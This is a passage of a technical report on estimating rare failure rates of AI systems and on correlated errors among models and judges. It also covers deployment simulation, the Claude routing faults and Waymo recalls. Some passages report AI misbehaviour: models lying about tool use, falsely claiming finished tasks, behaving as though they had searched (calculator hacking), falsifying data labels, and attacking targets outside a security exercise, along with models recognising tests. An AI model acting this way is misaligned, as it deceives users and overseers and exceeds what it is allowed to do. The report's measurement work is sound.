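On questions that both models got wrong, models from the same company gave the same answer more often, by 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm after adjusting for accuracy. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, possibly because their remaining errors come mostly from misleading questions or questions whose official answer is wrong. The measure excludes every question that either model got right, so it doesn't show how often two models are both wrong.

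### When two models both fail

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint error rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The team tested 15 open models, reading their judgements from both their answers and their internal activity. With one method of reading the internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with another method it was slightly higher for different-family pairs. Choosing a more accurate model helped more than choosing one from a different family.

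This conclusion may not carry over to rare failures. When error rates are around 10% or more, p₁p₂ is a large part of the joint failure rate. For two models that each fail once in 100,000 prompts, p₁p₂ is only one in 10 billion. Even a correlation of 0.01 would make both fail on about one in 10 million prompts, a thousand times the rate expected under independence. Nearly all of the joint failure rate then comes from the correlation, so an unrelated model could be much more useful as a check.

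It would be very hard to show that such a small correlation is absent. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need 30 billion trials without a joint failure to lower the upper bound on the joint failure rate to one in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software this reliable.

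### When every model fails

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) found that all 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A system that picks one of the models' answers can therefore get at most 94.8% of those problems right.

Correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three fail the first question, and each fails one other question alone. In another case, a different pair fails each of the first three questions, and no model fails the fourth. In both cases, each model fails half the questions and each pair fails together on one. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second. In Chen's data, a standard statistical model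 fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would be wrong on the same 2.3% of problems, less than half the observed share.

The format of the questions also mattered. On a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, the 52 models never all got the same question wrong. When Chen removed the answer options and had a panel of five models judge the answers, all the models got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong. Multiple choice makes such shared failures unlikely because at least one model usually guesses correctly. If 52 models guessed independently at random among four options, the chance that all would get a given question wrong is less than one in a million.

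Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families as judges. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the formula for effective sample size makes the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. With the same average correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

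All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those 51. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the judges' errors were reasonable readings that most people didn't share. The figure of 2.18 describes the evidence about each pair and does not reduce the number of pairs.

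| Study | What the number measures | Result | Under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer when two models are both wrong | 42% and 60% | 13% and 33% if wrong answers are random |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Correlation between two models' errors, across families | 0.26 | 0 |
| Chen | Problems that all 67 models get wrong | 5.2% | almost 0 |
| Kohli | Independent judges equivalent to a panel of nine | 2.18 | 9 |
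| Nogueira and colleagues | Share of the expected benefit of voting achieved | 43% to 44% | 100% |

Errors are still less correlated between models from different companies than between repeated runs of one model. In one of Chen's tests, errors had a correlation of 0.80 between samples from the best model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Votes among three different models were right about 2.7 percentage points more often than votes among three samples from the best one. Choosing the models carefully can improve accuracy a little more. Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models whose answers to unrelated prompts differed most in structure. Majority votes in these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes in equally capable groups.

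### Training the same recipe again

A developer who wants to predict the next model's failure rate from the current one's needs to know how much the rate varies between training runs. Whether the models fail on the same prompts is a separate question. Models from two runs could each fail once in 10,000 trials, but on completely different prompts. The first model's failure rate would then be a good prediction of the second's, but the prompts it failed on wouldn't help find the second model's failures.

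Eckhardt and Lee similarly distinguish the failure rate of one program from the average over all programs that the same process might produce. The two can be very different. In the 1986 experiment, one of the 27 programs produced 51% of all the failures, and 19 had failure rates below half the average. Anyone who tested a single program would probably have underestimated the expected failure rate of the next.

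Programmers probably differ from one another more than training runs that change only the seed, and none of the comparisons above isolates the effect of the seed. The retraining experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* isolated that effect and showed large differences between runs, but only in benchmark accuracy. A similar experiment on failures near 1 in 100,000 would need about 10 million trials per model to estimate each failure rate with a relative standard error of 10%. Five training runs would need about 50 million trials, and the estimated spread in failure rates between runs would still have a relative error of about 35%, or more if the rates were as uneven as those of the 1986 programs.

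Accurate models tend to share errors, so prompts that made the previous model fail are worth trying on the new one. But these prompts alone aren't enough to estimate the new model's failure rate, because it may also fail on prompts the previous model handled well.

### One judge for every trial

The same judge usually grades the trials, even when the models are unrelated. An early version of Chen's grading program misread long answers, which changed one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points. If the official answer to a maths problem is wrong, the judge marks every correct solution wrong, whichever model produced it.

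Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge detects, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate is

ps + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the judge detects 90% of failures, and its false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000. The table shows the expected results of a million trials.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
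|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless outputs | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

More than 99% of the recorded failures are false, and the measured rate is about 100 times the true one. Running more trials only narrows the interval around the wrong number. The 95% interval is roughly 950 to 1,070 per million with a million trials, and about 1,003 to 1,015 with 100 million. A system that never failed would have a measured rate of 1,000 per million, so a million trials could hardly distinguish it from this one.

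If the evaluator knew f and s exactly, she could solve the formula for p. But suppose she estimates f from 10,000 outputs known to be harmless and finds ten false alarms. The 95% interval for f is then about 480 to 1,840 per million, far too wide to find a true rate of 10 per million by subtraction. She would need about a billion harmless outputs to reduce the standard error of her estimate of f to 1 per million.

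Counting a failure only when two judges both flag it works well if their errors are independent. Two judges with false-alarm rates of 1 in 1,000 would then both flag about one harmless output per million. If their false alarms had a correlation of 0.391, the average among Kohli's judges, they would both flag about 390 per million, still 39 times the true failure rate. Asking the same judge again would usually help even less, because its repeated ratings are very similar.

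### Checking the flagged outputs

Having people read the flagged outputs is more effective. In the example, they would read 1,009 outputs instead of a million and, if they made no mistakes, confirm nine failures. The estimated failure rate would fall from 1,009 to 9 per million, with a 95% interval of 4 to 17. This estimate covers only failures that the judge can detect.

Having people check the flagged outputs removes the false alarms but doesn't find failures that the judge missed. If the judge detected only half of all failures, people would confirm about five, and the estimate would be half the true rate, with nothing in the flagged outputs to reveal the error. Reading a random sample of the unflagged outputs is a fair but weak test for missed failures. If 10,000 of them contained no failures, the upper bound on the rate of missed failures would still be 300 per million, or 30 times the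 true failure rate.

The evaluator can also test the judge on known failures, perhaps from a less safe model. If the judge detects 90 out of 100, she can divide the nine confirmed failures by 0.9 and estimate that there were ten. This correction is valid only if the judge detects the tested system's failures at the same rate as the known ones.

That assumption is doubtful when the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others and found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge. When both gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

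Some shared mistakes can be detected without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false, and this method could prove that at least 11% were. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

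## Forecasts and failures observed in deployed systems

The most direct way to check an earlier estimate of a system's failure rate is to count failures after release, when users write prompts that no evaluator chose and run them under conditions that no test copied exactly. In June 2026 OpenAI published a comparison of estimated and observed failures for several ChatGPT models.

### Simulating a release before it happens

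OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, cuts each one off just after a user message, and has the new model reply to the remaining part, called the prefix. A judge then checks the new replies for known kinds of failure, and the share that fail is the forecast failure rate for the new model.

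Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories of failure they tracked, 11 covered harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others covered dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the failure rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

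Drawing a fresh prefix at random for each trial keeps the design effect at 1 and breaks up clusters in the traffic. If one user provoked 500 failures in an afternoon, a random sample of 200,000 messages from a far larger number would probably include at most one of them. The binomial bounds therefore hold for traffic from the sampled period, but not necessarily for the following month.

OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. The limit was higher, at 2.86 per 100,000, for kinds of failure that nobody had thought to track. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, and the team assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times.

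The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, the day before any of its members looked at the real failure rates.

### How close the forecasts came

Across three releases and 20 categories, forecasts and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for an observed rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

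The correlation is weaker evidence of forecast accuracy than it seems. It would be the same if every forecast were ten times too low, and it is high partly because some failures are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2.

The table compares these two predictions with the observed rates for five of the categories. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

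| Failure | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would forecast failures better than the previous model's rates did, but the data did not support this. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count, which gives most weight to common failures. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It scored much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts, and these two differences almost exactly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

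The simulation did better in categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving a closer estimate than the previous rate in 8 of 11. But choosing those categories guarantees that the previous rate is off by at least that factor in each one, and a developer can't know before release which categories will qualify. The simulation's predictions of the direction of change are more useful. For harmful content whose rate changed by at least the same factor, it correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models fail.

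### The gap between the simulation and real use

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 failures per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast rate corresponds to three or four failures in a sample of 200,000. Chance could produce so few if the true rate were 5 per 100,000, but not if it were 35.

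To find the cause, the team ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on prefixes from its own users. This splits the error into two factors:

observed rate / forecast = (observed rate / simulated rate on new prefixes) × (simulated rate on new prefixes / forecast).

The first factor compares the same model on the same kind of traffic inside and outside the simulation, so it measures the mismatch between the test and production environments. The second measures the effect of using old conversations instead of new ones. The two can partly cancel each other out if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

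Environment mismatch was the main source of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The calculator hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the mismatch must account for a factor of at least 8.

More draws can't correct this, because they only make the estimate of the simulated rate more precise. With 20 million replies, the 95% interval for calculator hacking would be about 1.5 to 1.9 per 100,000, still far below 35.2. The replies all share the same error when used to estimate the production rate, even though they may be independent draws within the simulation.

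Before release, a developer can check for a mismatch between simulated and real failure rates by simulating the current model on its own traffic. GPT-5.2 had a simulated harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000 and a real one of 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the observed 63.4. But the mismatch isn't the same for every model. Across the nine harmful-content categories with published figures, this correction would have clearly improved four forecasts, hardly changed three and made two worse.

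Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that served real users, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to simulate because a web page or a folder of code may have changed since the original conversation. In a separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model imitated the tools' responses. A judge asked to identify the real session in each pair initially chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulations are realistic in ordinary sessions, but a judge could still miss a small difference that matters only for a rare failure.

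Deployment simulation largely avoids another kind of mismatch, in which a model recognizes a test and behaves differently. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of runs from conventional evaluations.

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations. When the team instead took prefixes from WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The older conversations still gave a rough idea of which failures are common.

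### A high rate, clusters or a change over time

Williams and colleagues also found that, for the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Users may have caused some of this variation, but so may OpenAI, which changed its standing instructions to the models during those weeks. Some of it may also be chance. With weekly samples of 50,000 conversations and a constant rate of 10 failures per 100,000, three failures one week and seven the next would be unremarkable.

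A burst of failures can therefore have several explanations. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and records 1,000 failures over ten days. The table gives three ways this could happen. If failures were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the variance of the daily count would be about equal to its mean of 100.

| Cause | Failures on each of the ten days | Variance divided by average |
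|---|---|---|
| High common rate | 92, 113, 97, 108, 85, 104, 99, 111, 90, 101 | 0.9 |
| Clusters of 20 | 60, 140, 100, 40, 180, 120, 80, 20, 160, 100 | 27 |
| Change on day six | 9, 12, 8, 11, 10, 188, 201, 179, 195, 187 | 90 |

A high common rate produces many failures because every request carries the same risk of 100 in a million. The failures are independent given that rate, so 1,000 of them give an estimate of the rate with a relative standard error of about 3%.

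Failures cluster when a prompt or condition recurs, for example when a popular post leads many people to ask the same question. If failures come in groups of 20, then 1,000 failures are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 14%. The long-run average is still a sensible summary.

An average failure rate is misleading if the rate changed during the period it covers. Here, a fault on day six raised the rate from about 10 to 190 per million. The average of 100 was not the true rate on any day, and only the last five days are evidence about the risk users face now. Within each half of the period, the counts vary no more than chance would predict.

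Grouping failures by prompt or user helps reveal clusters, and plotting them over time helps reveal changes in the failure rate. The two can be hard to tell apart in a short record because a cluster that lasts several days looks like a change in the rate.

### Requests that kept reaching the wrong server

Both effects appeared in faults that affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers on 5 August. These servers were set up for much longer texts and gave worse answers to ordinary requests. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. An accurate estimate from mid-August would have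 been too low by a factor of 20 in that hour.

The fault also clustered by user. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes this kind of dependence with two unknown probabilities, the probability that a run fails and the probability that a run fails if the previous run did. If the two are equal, a failure doesn't make the next run more likely to fail.

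To see the effect of stickiness, suppose 1,000 users each send 50 requests and 0.8% of all requests are misrouted. Every row of the table then has an average of 400 misrouted requests.

| Chance that the request after a misrouted one is also misrouted | Users affected | Misrouted requests per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (independent) | 331 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 46 | 8.6 |
| 100% | 8 | 50 |

For a given share of misrouted requests, stickiness means that fewer users encounter the fault, but affected users encounter it repeatedly. An evaluator who ran all her trials in one session would probably see the fault either many times or not at all.

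About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. Independent errors could produce this figure without any clustering. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one error. The evidence for clustering is Anthropic's description of the routing, and the company doesn't report how many times each user was affected.

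The share of requests that were misrouted also depended on where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A test of 10,000 requests through Google would have had at most a 4% chance of including a misrouted request. All these figures are for misrouted requests, and the share of those that led to a bad answer is unknown.

Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The other could remove the most probable token from consideration, but only with certain batch sizes and settings. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Canberra a probability of 97% and Sydney 2%, removing Canberra makes it answer Sydney about two times in three, a far larger change than ordinary rounding noise causes.

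Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and the results were noisy. The company now plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which should make changes in the failure rate easier to see.

### Miles driven by one program

Driverless taxis provide a longer record. Thousands of them run the same software, and their operator counts crashes per mile, much as a chatbot evaluator counts failures per trial.

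In 2013, US roads had 32,028 deaths in about 3 trillion miles of driving, according to Fortune (2016). That is 1.07 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 280 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 9 billion miles. At the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) similarly found in *Driving to safety* that proving reliability by driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the fleets of the time decades or centuries. The most experienced developer had then logged about 1.3 million miles.

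Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer. These figures imply about three such crashes where 58 would be expected. The exact 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so even at the upper end Waymo's rate would be about 15% of the human rate.

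This is strong evidence about the average over those miles, and pooling them to estimate it is valid, just as it is for trials from different workers. Using the average as a forecast also requires that the future miles resemble the past ones and that the software have the same failure rate.

The mix of roads matters because crash rates differ between cities. Waymo had 0.56 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The average over all its cities, 0.67, would rise if more of the driving moved to Los Angeles, even if the software stayed the same. The comparison with human drivers also covers only surface streets, not freeways.

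Vehicles in the same place on the same day share conditions. Waymo's recall notice to the US road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), lists 13 events in which a vehicle drove into a freeway construction zone: one in Phoenix on 11 April, five there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. If each day's events had a common cause, the 13 events give about as much information about the long-run rate as 13²/(1² + 5² + 7²), or 2.3, independent events. Waymo mentions other events without listing them, so the effective number of independent events is probably somewhat higher.

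That recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. A software fault is in every vehicle that runs the program, whereas a manufacturing fault in a brake part might affect only some of the cars that use the part. Each vehicle may still fail very rarely, since the software fault shows only when the vehicle encounters certain kinds of construction zone.

### What a software update does to earlier miles

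After a software update, even a large record of earlier driving can be irrelevant to a new failure. In late 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release had changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour, and the software sometimes inferred that the vehicle was blocking the bus. The first known case was on 22 September, and the recall covered all 3,067 vehicles with the software.

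CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that the fleet had driven 127 million miles by the end of that September. Nearly all of those miles came before the faulty release was in wide use. The earlier versions' record around school buses could not have revealed a fault that the release introduced.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software. This rule is hard to meet for a fleet that updates often. Waymo began replacing a faulty release after about seven weeks of wide use. At the fleet's later pace, which Waymo put at about 4 million miles a week, seven weeks would give 28 million miles. With no failures in that distance, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the death rate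 for human drivers.

Discarding all the earlier miles is often too strict, since an update to the map display probably doesn't affect braking. The old miles are still evidence about any part of the driving that the update didn't change, but someone has to argue from the design that those parts are unchanged. Another approach is to model the change over time. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted trends to human takeovers during 51 months of Waymo's road tests. They suggest such models could help plan tests. A smooth trend can capture gradual improvement, but it would not have predicted the sudden fault with school buses.

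The release is the natural unit for sudden faults. Even if 30 similar releases in a row had introduced no serious fault, the next could still have an almost 10% chance of introducing one, no matter how many miles each of the 30 had driven. Deployment simulation avoids part of this problem because it uses the older model's conversations only as prefixes and scores only the new model's replies.

Updates meant to fix a fault also need fresh evidence that they work. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents with buses in November 2025 after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed,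 because most of the known violations came after it.

The construction-zone fix had a similar history. Waymo finished updating its vehicles on 29 June 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its taxis had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California banned the vehicles from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued a recall that appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488. Waymo is still working on a software fix.

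## Audits of how published evaluations report repeated draws

Waymo's construction-zone recall notice lists the date and place of each event, so readers can see that 13 events happened on only three days. Failure counts from AI evaluations need similar details. In July 2026 Kaur examined eight public test sets and nine developers' reports to see what readers can conclude from them.

### Eight test sets and nine developers' reports

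A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100 has less than a 5% chance of a clean result if the set has at least 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets are that large. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a set needs at least 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight has that many. The table gives the chance of a clean result for five of the sets.

| Test set | Prompts | Failure rate of 1 in 100 | Failure rate of 1 in 1,000 |
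|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | almost 0 | 12.2% |

The sets don't all measure the same kind of failure. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Finding no failures on either doesn't put an upper bound on how often a model gives harmful answers.

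Comparing two models takes more prompts than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. Kaur calculated that an evaluator using one of the eight sets would have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting that fall, depending on the set.

A single failure in 520 prompts can be reassuring, because it can favour the lower of two candidate failure rates. An evaluator should expect about five failures if the rate is 1% and about three if it is 0.5%. Seeing no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1, and seeing one still favours it by about 7 to 1. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure instead favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1.

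All these figures assume independent trials, and Kaur assumed the failure rates instead of measuring them. Kaur points out that authors often build test sets from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. If AdvBench's prompts came in groups of ten with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones, fewer than the required 299. These values are illustrative, because Kaur did not estimate the correlation for any of the sets.

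The unit of analysis is also easy to get wrong when people attack a model interactively. Kaur counts 100 prompts from one expert as a single trial if the expert adapts each prompt to the previous reply. A second trial would have to start over without using what the first revealed.

The prompts may also come from the wrong population. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages that real users sent to chatbots. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the users' messages. The two sets therefore don't represent ordinary use, though they might still resemble real attacks.

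The nine developer reports came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the newest was from May 2025. Across all nine, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and found no information on the dependence between trials. Kaur calls this review preliminary and leaves the full audit to a separate publication. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that might benefit from demand for more testing. The calculations for the test sets are easy to check, but the review of the reports depends more on Kaur's judgement.

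### Four flagged prompts for Claude 2

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 gives the number of flagged prompts, four out of 328, but not the number of harmful responses among the five drawn for each prompt at temperature 1. According to Kaur, Anthropic noted in the card that about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were harmful. If that means two or three of the five, and each of the other three prompts had between one and five harmful responses, the total was between 5 and 18. The table shows the two extremes.

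| Harmful responses on the four prompts | Total | Rate per response | Intraclass correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.3% | 0.10 | 1,180 |
| 3, 5, 5, 5 | 18 | 1.1% | 0.92 | 350 |

Both rows are compatible with four flagged prompts, but the second has more than three times as many harmful responses. The share of flagged prompts also depends on the number of draws. If Anthropic had drawn only one response per prompt, the expected number of flagged prompts would have been 1 in the first row and 3.6 in the second. With 100 draws per prompt, the number flagged might have been much higher than four, because some of the other 324 prompts could have low failure rates.

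### NIST's mixed model

In AI 800-3, published in February 2026, NIST calls accuracy on a benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy".

Evaluators often calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of AI 800-3, this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

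NIST also recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates how much results vary between questions and how much they vary between repeated runs of the same question. A simple version for failures is

ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = a + bᵢ,

where pᵢ is the failure rate on prompt i, a sets the general level of risk, and bᵢ is the amount by which prompt i differs from a typical prompt. The model assumes that the values of bᵢ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Given pᵢ, repeated runs are independent. If σ is zero, every prompt has the same failure rate. If σ is 2, a prompt one standard deviation riskier than a typical one has odds of failure e², or about 7.4, times as high.

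In NIST's comparison of 22 language models on three benchmarks, mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

Two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard show why it is useful to separate variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. However, the models' results varied more between questions and less between repeated runs on "Penguins in a Table" than on "Formal Fallacies".

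Suppose each task has 100 questions and a model's accuracy is 83% on both. Suppose also that its accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points on the penguin task and 15 on the other. These standard deviations are invented, but NIST also found more variation between questions on the penguin task. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

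| Task | One run each, for similar questions | Ten runs each, for similar questions | Ten runs each, for these 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a Table | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Formal Fallacies | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

With one run per question, the two scores look equally precise. After ten runs, the penguin score is more precise than the other for the fixed questions but less precise for other similar questions. Readers cannot work this out if an evaluator reports only "83%, ten runs per question."

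Mixed models also estimate the difficulty of each question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between these estimates and the difficulty labels the question writers assigned. If the same is true of safety tests, experts may not be good at guessing which prompts are risky.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested AI models on bias and safety questions with and without web search. To account for repeated runs, its statistical analysis let difficulty vary by prompt.

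For rare failures, however, the assumption of a normal distribution matters more. That distribution would fit poorly in the earlier example, where one prompt in 1,000 carries all the risk. If no runs fail, the data can't determine σ. Even when the model fits, the rate on a typical prompt can be far below the average. For example, if σ = 2 and a typical prompt fails once in 1,000 runs, the average rate over all prompts is about six in 1,000.

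NIST is also drafting more general advice, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked for comments on the draft by 31 March 2026. The draft is meant to encourage voluntary adoption.

### System cards from the second half of 2026

Some recent reports give much more detail than those in Kaur's review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes exact counts from tests by OpenAI, the evaluation organization Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The table adds exact 95% intervals, calculated as if all the trials were independent.

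| Failure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work (OpenAI) | 34 of 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.043% to 0.088% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task (Apollo) | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| Attacks on targets outside a security exercise (UK institute) | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |

The coding test simulated deployment on 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI employees, with only one draw per task. But tasks from the same employee or project may be related, and a design effect of 2 would widen the interval to about 0.037%–0.100%. The count comes from an automated monitor, so it may also include false alarms.

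Apollo's 10,000 runs all used one simulated research task, so they provide little information about other tasks. In another 20,000 runs, Apollo explained in the prompt what harm inaccurate data would cause, and the model never falsified a label. By the rule of three, the failure rate with that wording is below 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate observed without it.

The UK institute also found that the wording of the instructions had a large effect. Its count of 2 in 500 came from instructions that explicitly prohibited internet access. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the count was 60 in 499, a rate about 30 times as high. OpenAI's summary of the test gives the number of samples but not the number of different scenarios, which readers need to judge how well either rate applies to new scenarios.

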